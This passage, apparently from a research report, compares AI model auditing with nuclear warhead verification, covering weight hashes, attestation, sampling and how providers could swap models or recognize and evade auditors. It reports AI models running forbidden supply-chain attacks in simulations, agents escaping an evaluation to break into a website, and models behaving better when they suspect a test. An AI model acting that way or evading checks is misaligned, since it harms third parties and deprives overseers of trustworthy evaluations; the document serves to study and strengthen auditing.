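| System prompt | No | Yes, if the measured software includes it | Yes, if the log holds the full input | Often, but it can look like a swapped model |
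| Routing | No | Yes, if customers encrypt requests to the enclave | Yes, if the sample includes a rerouted answer | Only if the test questions trigger it |
| Filters | No | Yes, if they run inside the enclave | Only if the log also shows what the filter did | Only if the test questions trigger them |
| Tools | No | The list of tools, but not what an outside tool returns | The model's use of a tool, but not the tool itself | Only if the test questions call for them |
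| Sampling settings, such as temperature | No | Yes, unless each request sets its own | Yes, but small changes are hard to detect | Often, but they can look like a swapped model |

Routing and filters are especially easy to miss because they may affect only rare, dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, automatically sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor who only asked Fable 5 to name a color or schedule a meeting would never get an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this rerouting, but the same test would also miss rerouting that a provider kept secret.

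Full attestation does best in the table, but only if the provider puts everything inside enclaves. Astra's filters include several other models. OpenAI describes fast classifiers that sort content by topic and pass anything suspicious to another model, which can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers read Astra's activations while it writes. Attesting only Astra and its serving software would not detect a change to the filters.

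### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organizations Anthropic has vetted.

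Fable and Mythos count as the same model if only the weights have to match, but not if the whole system does. The difference between them is what a safety auditor would care about. If a provider had auditors examine Fable and then gave the public Mythos, the weight hash would match, and recomputing the answers would show that the right weights had produced them. An outside test using ordinary questions would probably miss the change too, but one that included requests Fable is supposed to block could reveal it quickly.

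Anthropic tested whichever configuration suited the question and noted its choice in each section. It used Mythos to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to measure what ordinary customers get. This is sensible. However, readers can't tell from the names alone what the company tested. In its summary, Anthropic says Mythos has "more permissive safeguards", but in its description of the tests it says Mythos "has no safeguards".

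The system prompt can also differ. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results when Anthropic tested the model on its own chat service. A customer who uses the same weights without those instructions gets a model that handles harmful requests less well.

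Some tests also use weights that ordinary customers don't receive. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe letting outside testers use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety training, to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. According to OpenAI, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. The helpful-only version's hash wouldn't match the public product's, but that wouldn't be evidence of cheating. Testers have to report which weights produced each result.

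### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach their targets through software the targets rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out an attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI ran these tests before Astra's public release, with the model's cyber classifiers (filters for hacking content) switched off.

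OpenAI's *path to astra* describes several layers of protection against hacking, including refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of abuse. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place, because they are in the weights. In OpenAI's tests, the public version, which has both, completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a security flaw. The figure was 92% under Daybreak Blue, an arrangement for authorized security work.

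The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the public product would attack anyone, and AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior. The figure is still useful for learning what happens if the safeguards fail. OpenAI gives a similar reason for an earlier AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which AISI disabled the classifiers "to measure underlying capability". To connect the Astra result to the public product, an auditor would need to know whether OpenAI changed the weights between AISI's test and the release. A weight hash from the day of the test could show that, but the auditor would need separate evidence about the classifiers.

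OpenAI ran its own test of whether Astra stays within bounds, also without cyber safeguards, and the ranking was reversed. It gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks. Astra behaved better than Sol in one situation and worse in another, so an auditor who claims that two models behave alike has to say in which situations.

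Whether two models match also depends on how the auditor scores their behavior. In a later AISI test, again with safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. They were the same on a pass-or-fail basis, but the typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

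### Judging the whole by one part

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an abstraction error as a wrong conclusion that comes from examining one part, or a simplified version, as if that were enough to judge a whole system or company. It would be an abstraction error to conclude from AISI's result that the public Astra attacks other people's software in 29.2% of cases, or from the 2.4% figure that Astra's weights pose little danger if someone steals them.

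Warhead inspectors are less likely to make this mistake because they only need to know whether a warhead matches the template. People want to learn more from an AI audit than whether the weights match.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine more than the product, because risk comes from a company's software, hardware and management together, and a model can cause harm without ever reaching customers. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Confirming that the product on sale matched the audited one would not have prevented that attack.

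Brundage and colleagues give a good reason to audit companies as well as models, but comparing models is still useful because someone has to establish which weights and filters a product uses before judging how well the company manages them. They also accept that the top two of their four audit levels, which would rely least on a company's own word, are not yet feasible.

### An audit report with an expiry condition

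Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They recommend that each finding come with explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. This would settle most of the dispute about what has to match, since the auditor could apply a different standard to each finding.

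| Finding | Parts it depends on | Changes that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon | Weights | Further training |
| The product refuses nearly all requests to write attack code | Weights, system prompt, filters, routing, type of account | A change to any of these |
| The agent rarely spends money without asking | Weights, system prompt, tools | New weights, a reworded approval policy or a new payment tool |

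The first finding would apply equally to Fable and Mythos, and would still hold if the provider replaced every filter, so a weight hash is the right check for it. The refusal finding would apply only to the configuration the auditors tested. Confirming it would require attestation of the filters as well as the weights, or repeated outside tests with requests that should trigger the filters.

Filters are the hardest part to write a rule for, because providers have good reasons to change them often. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests. If every adjustment voided the audit, providers would have a reason to delay fixes. The auditor could instead keep a secret set of dangerous and harmless requests and treat the audit as valid as long as each new filter did at least as well on them as the old one. The report would then require an exact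 match for the weights, a permitted range for settings such as temperature, and a repeat test for the filters.

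## Whether the audited model is a sound reference

An audit report can set separate rules for weights, settings and filters, but each rule compares the deployed model with the one the auditors examined, so a match is only as reliable as that reference. If an arms inspector accepts a fake warhead as the template, later fakes of the same kind will pass, however precise the comparison is.

A panel of specialists at Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that, under the proposal behind the bubble-detector experiment, a host could present a series of items that all match one another but are all empty containers (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, 2015). A later Sandia device compares two objects directly and stores no template, but it has the same gap. Both parties still have to agree on one authentic warhead, and they then treat anything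 that matches it as authentic too (R&D World, *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements*, 2017).

### Choosing a warhead that is probably real

No comparison can show that the first warhead is real, so researchers rely on how it is chosen. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) propose in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and take a warhead from a missile they pick at random. A country's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles, so a warhead chosen this way is very probably real. Vavrek and colleagues suggest the same kind of visit.

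Marleau and colleagues point out that the host could still have planted a fake in a missile for the inspectors to find. They propose picking several warheads from a large number of missiles and checking that they all match. Fetter and Cochran describe such a procedure in *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information*. The host lists every place where it keeps warheads of a given type. The inspectors visit several of them at short notice, choose about ten warheads in total and ship them in tagged, sealed containers to the dismantlement plant. A machine there records the gamma rays from all of them, and the combined record becomes the template.

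Sampling ten warheads is much better than sampling one. Suppose the host has put identical fakes on half its missiles. A single pick has a 50% chance of producing a fake reference, but ten picks are all fake only about once in 1,000 tries. Almost all the other samples contain both kinds, and the mismatch reveals the cheating. If only 10% of the missiles carry fakes, the sample is mixed about 65% of the time. In the remaining cases all ten warheads are genuine, so the template is sound and the fakes will fail against it later. To have even a 35% chance of getting ten fakes accepted, the host would need them on 90% of its missiles, which would leave it with very little deterrent.

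Fetter and Cochran also considered a host that slips one odd warhead into the sample of ten. The variation among those ten sets the tolerance for later checks, so the odd one could make normal variation look large and let through fakes that a tighter limit would have stopped. They therefore want the computer to compare each warhead with the other nine, then each pair with the other eight, and so on, and to alert the inspectors if any subgroup stands out. The same trick would work on an AI audit that allows a tolerance. A provider could add unusually noisy software to the list of honest configurations, which would widen the tolerance.

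The question is still open, according to Vavrek and colleagues, because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country keeps track of its stockpile. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) still relies on a randomly chosen deployed weapon and leaves the arrangements to treaty negotiators. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, so inspectors would need a new agreement before they could choose a weapon. The deterrence argument also gives little assurance about a warhead type that exists only in storage, since no missile depends on it.

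### Looking after the reference

Once the inspectors have a good reference, they have to keep it good. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues discuss this problem for measuring equipment in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*. An inspector picks one of several identical detectors to use and another to take home and take apart. This helps only if neither detector changes after the choice, which is hard to ensure because one of them may stay in the host's building for months.

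Hecla and Danagoulian put the reference warhead in the joint custody of both countries from the moment it leaves the missile. The protocol that the Sandia panel reviewed requires the reference warhead to be present at every later measurement. In a conference paper on the same review, Marleau and colleagues point out that this burdens the inspectors, who must be able to account for the warhead between inspections as well as during them. The panel wondered whether some protocol could link an item measured today with the reference as it was when the treaty began, so that nobody would have to guard a warhead for years, but left this as a topic for research.

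For a file, a recorded hash provides what the panel was looking for, because it works just as well on a copy the provider has held for five years. This is probably the clearest advantage AI auditors have over warhead inspectors.

A hash doesn't preserve the model, though. If the provider deletes a retired version, the auditors can't rerun their tests on it. Somebody has to store the weights for as long as anyone relies on the audit, and the provider will want a say in who stores them.

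### A model handed over and a model drawn from the servers

Auditors could make the equivalent of an unannounced visit by choosing, without warning, some of the servers that are answering customers and examining the models running there. The argument for trusting this reference is stronger than the one for warheads, because inspectors have to infer from a country's need for a deterrent that its missile carries a real warhead. Auditors would not need a similar inference, since a model that is answering customers is the product.

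The usual alternative is a model that the developer hands over, often before release. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting as adversaries. They also noted that developers often change a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it.

A model specially prepared for the audit is less of a threat if the auditors later require the deployed model to match it exactly. A treaty needs its reference to be a real warhead, but an audit only needs its reference to be the model that people use. If a provider showed the auditors an unusually cautious model and then had to serve exactly that model, the public would be better off. The auditors could detect a switch to another model because the hashes would differ.

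The danger is that the hash and the test results belong to different models, which is the closest AI equivalent of a fake reference warhead. An auditor who tests through the developer's interface has no direct access to the weights. The developer could send the auditor's questions to a cautious model A and give the auditor the hash of model B. Model B would then pass every later hash comparison, even though the auditor never tested it.

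Auditors can make sure the hash comes from the machine that answers their questions by running the tests on their own computer, or in an enclave that signs the model's hash together with the results, as in the *Attestable Audits* protocol. If the developer allows neither, auditors can ask it to record the test answers and later rerun a random sample of the tests on weights with the declared hash.

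### Auditing before release and again afterwards

An audit before release can't use the random draw, because no servers are running the model for customers yet. The developer may have dozens of candidate versions, and one picked at random might never be sold. Waiting until the model is public would solve this but would expose people to any problems the audit was meant to find. Auditors can instead combine an audit before release with a random draw after it.

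Suppose a provider plans to launch a model in May.

1. In March, the auditors test the model that the provider hands over, in an enclave that signs the hash of the weights along with the results.
2. The provider signs the same hash and the auditors publish it, so neither side can later claim that the audit was about another file.
3. At the launch in May, attested servers show the hash of the weights they have loaded. If it differs, the provider has to show that the new file is an approved conversion of the old one, or the auditors have to test again, or the audit report has to state that it doesn't cover the product.
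4. In September, on a day the auditors choose, they pick ten servers at random from those answering customers, check the hashes and repeat the audit on one of the copies.

The provider commits to the hash before anybody can confirm that it belongs to the real product. The check comes later, on deployed servers, much as the host's punched card has to match a warhead that the inspectors choose. If half the servers were running a different model, ten servers picked at random would all match the hash only about once in 1,000 tries. Ten matches are weak evidence against a smaller substitution, since a provider running another model on 5% of its servers would pass 60% of the time.

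Repeating the audit can be useful even if the hashes match in September. Testers get better at finding hidden abilities, so they may find more in the same weights the second time. The deployed copies also run with a system prompt, filters and perhaps an adapter that the auditors may not have seen in March.

The scheme is weakest between the launch and the draw, when the public depends on the launch check alone. A provider could shorten this period by releasing the model to a small group of customers first and letting the auditors draw from the servers that group uses before everyone else gets access.

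### The Maverick that people voted for

In April 2025, a public ranking showed how easily a reference and a product can differ, even without secrecy. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for what it called an "experimental chat version", according to the launch text reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

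The version that people could download was a different model from the ranked one. Meta acknowledged this in its fine print and described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Users soon noticed that the public model lacked the ranked version's lively, emoji-filled style. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers in them.

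LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized to please voters. It then ranked the public version, which placed behind GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several other models, most of them fairly old. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

In Meta's defense, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and the entry had "Experimental" in its name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But the entry carried no notice that the result did not apply to the model people could download. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

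The evaluators had a genuine Meta model, but people read the result as if it described another model with nearly the same name. Auditors need to worry about this fault too, although a ranking by popular vote is very different from a safety audit. A rule requiring the ranked entry to have the same hash as the published weights would have caught the mismatch on the first day. Users caught it within days anyway, because anybody could run the public version and compare. Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret would have found it harder to detect.

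### A model that recognizes the test

Even if the provider is honest and the hashes match at every step, the auditors can still be wrong about the model, because a model may respond differently when it recognizes a test. Warhead inspectors don't have this problem, because plutonium emits the same gamma rays whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported on a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test, the method cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers showed experimentally that this belief lowers the rate of covert actions, so they could not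 rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

An audit can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognizes tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 80% of the auditors' tests, they will measure a rate of 2%. In deployment, where it doesn't suspect a test, the same model will misbehave five times as often. The matching hash correctly shows that the audited and deployed files are the same, but it doesn't show that the 2% rate applies in deployment.

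Taking the model from a production server doesn't help by itself, because a copy with the same weights will recognize the same tests. Auditors could instead read a random sample of the model's logged work for customers, where nothing indicated a test. This raises privacy problems, which the provider could reduce by removing personal details or asking some customers for permission. Sampling is also inefficient for finding rare behavior. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 sessions needs to read about 300,000 sessions.

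Auditors could also look for abilities that the model doesn't readily show. Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance by developers and models as an unsolved problem in evaluation, and they think auditors may need to examine the inside of a model or train it further to find out what it can do. They also suggest that it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out all the abilities of a sufficiently advanced model. The audit would then establish only a lower limit on the model's abilities, which is useful but less than most readers of an audit report expect.

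A matching hash still has one use when the audit is flawed. If a deployed model does something the audit ruled out, the match shows that the audit missed the behavior and that the provider did not swap the weights.

### When the model changes

A warhead template can last for years, with some allowance for aging, but model weights change far more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. At that pace, the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could easily miss a version.

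Registering the new hash after each change takes only minutes of computing. Repeating the whole audit takes far more work, and whether it is necessary depends on what changed. Scher and Thiergart propose tamper-proof version records that could show whether one model derives from another "with only a small number of changes", and suggest capping how much a model may change between the outside test and its release.

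The number of changes is a poor guide to their importance, however, because the small change that removes a model's refusals would invalidate most of a safety audit's findings. Auditors would do better to rerun a fixed set of their most important tests after every update, and to repeat the full audit when further training could have added dangerous abilities.

Auditors also have to watch for slow drift. Suppose the audited model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the rule lets each update refuse up to one percentage point less than the version before it. After ten updates the model could be down to 89% without breaking the rule. The auditors should therefore compare every update with the original reference as well as with its predecessor. Fetter and Cochran worried similarly about a host that removes 10% of the plutonium from many of its warheads, a difference that might be too small to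 notice in any one of them. They proposed adding each accepted warhead to the reference set and continuing to check whether any group within it differs from the rest. An auditor could do the same with the test results of every version since the first audit.

Even a model that never changes needs a new audit periodically, because testing methods keep improving. For a powerful model, a year seems a reasonable maximum time between audits.

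### Whether rerunning some of the training would help

Scher and Thiergart mention that an auditor could also vouch for a reference by rerunning parts of its training and checking that the result has the same hash as the weights in use. The developer would save the weights at regular points during training, along with the data and settings used between them. The auditor would load one saved version, repeat the training up to the next and compare hashes. Since the last saved version should be the finished model, these checks would connect the product to its declared training data.

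Rerunning a thousandth of a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Illinois law begins to apply, would take 10^23 operations. That is about 26,000 times as much computing as rerunning the 3,200 answers in Cankaya's example. The rerun would also have to be exact, because a single rounding difference gives a different hash, and Cankaya demonstrated exact repetition for answers, not for training. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected it to take one to four years before anyone could reliably use enclaves to match the trained, tested and deployed versions of a model. They called a data center that both sides trust enough to rerun such work "a tall order".

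Random sampling works badly here too. If a developer has tampered with one of 1,000 stretches of training, an auditor who reruns ten at random has a 1% chance of including it. The final stretches deserve the most attention, because a developer would turn a general model into a special version for testers there. Maverick's experimental and public versions presumably shared most of their training, so an auditor who reran only the early part would have found nothing wrong with either.

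A successful rerun of the training would show where the weights came from, which matters to an auditor who suspects hidden training data or a backdoor added at the end. But if the backdoor came from the declared data, the rerun would reproduce it exactly. To check only whether they had the right model, auditors can compare honest hashes from the test machine and the production servers, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

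### What would settle it

A trial could settle the identity part of the question. Some of the developer's staff would try to get a bad reference past a team of auditors, for instance by answering the test questions with one model and declaring the hash of another. The auditors would then publish how often they noticed. Fetter and Cochran wanted the same kind of "red-teaming" for their warhead fingerprints.

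Testing whether a model behaves the same way in audits and in deployment needs a different experiment. Auditors would take one set of weights and measure how often it breaks its rules in their tests and in a random sample of its ordinary work. If the two rates agreed for several kinds of misbehavior, the audited model would be a fair guide to the deployed one. If they didn't, the audit's favorable findings would be the ones in doubt. A refusal may mean only that the model recognized the test, but a model that helps build a weapon during a test can certainly do so, whether or not it thought it was being tested.

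## Whether a provider could swap models after the audit

Even if the auditors examined the real product and tested it well, the provider could deploy a different model the next day. Its motive for swapping would affect both how likely a swap is and how hard it would be to detect.

### What a cheat gains

A country that cheats on a warhead treaty hands over a fake so it can keep the real weapon. The fake is worth less than the real one, so inspectors know to look for missing or inferior material.

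A provider could have several reasons to swap models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could charge for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 but save money by answering with the 70-billion-weight version, which needs about a sixth of the computing per token. A provider might also switch to a more capable model to keep up with a competitor without waiting for another audit, or to one that refuses less because refusals annoy customers. An auditor who only looked for a drop in quality would miss these last two swaps.

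A provider has to swap a lot of its traffic to save much money. *API-TAIL* calls small fractions the economically relevant case because they leave most answers untouched, but sending 5% of requests to a model that costs a sixth as much to run saves only about 4% of the computing bill. A provider can, however, give a few favored customers a model without refusals by swapping a tiny fraction of its traffic. This swap should probably worry a safety auditor most, and it is also the hardest to find by sampling.

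### Checking once and checking for years

A warhead that passes inspection goes under seal to be dismantled and, as Vavrek and colleagues describe, then counts toward the host's treaty obligations. A hoax has to fool the inspectors only once. If the seals hold, the host cannot switch the object afterward.

A model stays in service for months after the audit, and the provider can replace it in minutes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Real Money, Fake Models* that a service may pass a test in one period and fail later. They advise researchers who depend on such services to repeat a short test every day or every few thousand requests. Some companies that resell access to models now display badges saying "model verification passed", but a customer can't learn from the badge which model is running today.

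Repeated checks also produce repeated false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag an honest provider about 18 times a year. Even at the warhead machine's 0.1% rate, an honest provider would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The auditor therefore has to count flags over time instead of reacting to each one.

In the hardest of the short-answer trials in *API-TAIL*, a provider that diverted 5% of its requests failed only 9% of audits, while the worst honest service under the same conditions failed 3.5%. A single audit barely distinguishes the two, but over 100 audits the cheating provider would fail about nine and the honest service three or four. The audits are cheap enough to repeat that often, though this works only if the cheating provider doesn't notice them.

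The reference can change as well. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of resellers, collects new answers from the developer's official service in every round, so a change there doesn't count against the reseller. An auditor checking the developer itself has to rely on a stored reference instead.

### What customers of resellers received

Most of the field evidence concerns resellers, which promise to pass each request on to the developer's model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", resellers that don't document where they send requests and offer models in countries where the developers don't sell them. (An API is the connection through which software uses a model.) They identified 17 such services, which appeared in the code of 187 research papers.

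Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three services. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the best match was a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the best match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

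To test LLMmap's reliability, the researchers set up six services, three honest and three with a swapped model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the swaps 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, it would flag about one of 24 honest services, so chance doesn't explain the 11 it flagged.

The individual cases are harder to interpret. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a swap that seems unlikely to save money. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The team concedes that a swap for such a small model should have produced a much larger gap. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3% on the same competition. The tool may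 have misidentified GPT-5, or the resellers may have used the small model for only some requests.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten resellers with 55 questions, each asked five times per model. They trained a classifier on answers from the official services, and it recognized 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. Of the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, five had recognition rates between 89% and 97%, but three were below 50%, the lowest at 13%. Two of the ten also charged more for GPT-4o than their published prices implied, one by 8% and the other by 63%.

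*What the Middleman Delivers* found five resellers that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They may have inflated the counts to overcharge customers, or they may have added a lot of their own text to each request.

Companies that host models with public weights have also failed tests. Wang and colleagues report that Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who developed Model Equality Testing, flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models. Zhu and colleagues compared four commercial services with copies of the models on their own machines and found that two were clearly different.

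These results show that customers often don't get what a reseller advertises. They are much weaker evidence about developers, because the tests of closed models used the developer's official service as the reference. Nobody has published a comparable rate for developers that serve their own models.

### Fraud, faults and settings

None of these percentages is a rate of fraud. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service's answers match a different model from the one it sells, but they say this doesn't establish what the operator intended. Lin and colleagues also couldn't determine the causes of what they measured.

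A service can run the right model badly. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested. But the model's accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The team suspects that the resellers had switched off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money. If so, their settings lowered the accuracy even though the weights matched.

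Other differences come from ordinary engineering. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared companies that served the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these to quantization and differences in low-level software. With a test this sensitive, detecting a difference is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

Miao and colleagues found with their own test that settings can also make an honest service fail. *API-TAIL* found that the developer of one of the models it tested applies a penalty that discourages the model from reusing words. It also set aside 10 of 36 services because they used 4-bit weights, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. Some of these services documented these practices, so customers who read the documentation had no reason to feel cheated.

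An auditor can learn something about the cause of a model mismatch by checking which accounts it affects. A software fault usually affects auditors and ordinary customers alike. If only the auditors' accounts get the audited model, an accident is much less plausible, though the auditor should first check whether the provider has announced that it treats some accounts differently.

### Careless, calculating and determined providers

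A provider that makes honest mistakes doesn't try to hide them, so almost any regular check will help. Automatically hashing the weights when each server starts would catch a wrong file, and a simple outside test might catch a wrong setting. The provider will probably welcome both checks.

A fairly modest chance of being caught can deter the covert adversaries that Cankaya describes, who cheat only where they expect not to be caught. Suppose a swap would save a provider $10 million a year and being caught would cost it $200 million in fines and lost customers. Cheating would then lose money on average once the yearly chance of being caught passed 5%. Deterrence works only if the provider believes the odds and can't blame a mismatch on rounding.

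The same calculation is less reassuring for a treaty between rival states. A government could gain more from cheating than it would lose from any penalty the other side can impose, in which case a 5% chance of being caught would not deter it.

A determined adversary also spends money to defeat the check itself. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a study showing that a weaker model can be trained to pass as another in tests of this kind. A skilled provider might also attack the enclave hardware in its own building. Against such an adversary, auditors need a machine they control and evidence the provider can't prepare in advance.

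### Four ways to swap a model

The table assumes the auditor has a hash of the audited weights, the enclaves are sound, the provider's records are complete and accurate, and audits happen at intervals. "File hash" means the provider shows the auditor a matching file without tying it to any answers.

| What the provider does | File hash | Attested answers | Recomputation | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
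| Replaces the model for everybody | Misses it, unless the swap is a mistake | Catch it at once | One rerun answer is enough | Usually catch a different model, but often miss a near copy |
| Replaces it for 5% of requests | Misses it | Catch it when an affected customer's software checks the evidence | 59 random answers give a 95% chance | Anything from 0% to 96% with 200 requests, depending on the substitute |
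| Gives auditors the audited model and customers another | Misses it | Catch it only if customers check too | Catches it if the sample comes from customers' requests | Miss it if the provider recognizes the auditor |
| Swaps the model between checks | Misses it | Catch it if customers check every session | Catches it if the sample covers the whole period | Miss it if the provider can predict the dates |

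The range from 0% to 96% comes from *API-TAIL*. Sending more requests improves detection in some cases. For one pair of Qwen models with 10% of requests diverted, increasing the number of requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate from 33% to 62%.

After finding a partial swap, an auditor can estimate its size. Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask the model for random numbers or strings and count the answers that look unusual for the claimed model. Write f for the share of unusual answers from the suspect service, a for the share from the genuine model and q for the share from the substitute. The diverted fraction is then

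ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

If 2% of genuine answers look unusual, 62% of the substitute's do, and 8% of the service's do, the provider has diverted (8 − 2) / (62 − 2), or 10%, of the requests. When the auditor doesn't know the substitute, assuming that all of its answers look unusual gives a lower limit, here about 6%. In tests on commercial models that were easy enough to tell apart, the method detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. It estimated the diverted fraction to within four percentage points if the team had already collected answers from the substitute.

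A warhead has no close equivalent of this strategy. Vavrek and colleagues built a partial hoax by replacing half the uranium in a mock warhead with lead, but the lead is there every time someone measures the object. A provider can answer 19 requests with the audited model and the twentieth with a different one.

### Fifty-nine requests

Suppose the provider sends a random 5% of its traffic to a different model, and the auditor can always detect the switch by rerunning an answer. An auditor who reruns 59 answers then has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one from the wrong model.

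If the auditor sends those 59 requests from an account that the provider has identified, the provider answers all of them with the audited model. The chance of detection is then zero, however many requests the auditor sends. If the provider recognizes only four out of five of the auditor's requests, it diverts 5% of the rest, which is 1% of all the auditor's requests. The chance of detection with 59 requests is then about 45%, and the auditor needs 299 to get back to 95%.

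A provider could easily recognize many published tests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin send the same request for random output repeatedly. Lin and colleagues ask for every answer in the same unusual format. Zhu and colleagues take their questions from a public collection that a provider could copy. They say they haven't tried their test against a provider that knows how it works and reroutes the prompts most likely to reveal a swap.

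Warhead researchers face a version of this problem, because a host could build a hoax that looks right from the one side it expects inspectors to measure. Vavrek and colleagues address this by measuring the warhead in random orientations, since a hoax that gives the right signal from every direction is difficult to build.

Auditors can do better by drawing the sample afterwards from requests that ordinary users have already sent. The steps could run as follows.

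1. For a week, the provider answers its customers and records each request and answer.
2. It gives the auditor a hash of the complete set of records.
3. The auditor draws 59 records by a method nobody can predict, such as rolling dice in front of both sides.
4. The provider hands over those records, and the auditor checks them against the hash and reruns them.

The provider can't tell which requests will be checked when they arrive, because the sample is chosen later, and the hash prevents it from changing the records afterwards. It could still leave diverted traffic out of the records altogether. Sampling also reduces privacy because it uses people's real conversations, though there are only 59 and they can be rerun on a sealed machine.

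Even a good random sample rarely catches a swap aimed at a few people. If the provider gives an unrestricted model to customers who account for 0.01% of its traffic, a sample of 59 answers has a 0.6% chance of including one of theirs, and the auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The auditor can use a smaller sample by deciding in advance which kinds of requests matter and sampling only those. Suppose 0.2% of all traffic concerns hacking or dangerous biology, and every request sent to the unrestricted model falls into that group. Those requests then make up 5% of the group, so 59 samples from it give a 95% chance of finding one. But the auditor has to sort the records itself, because a cheating provider would file the swapped requests under something harmless.

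### Blind trials

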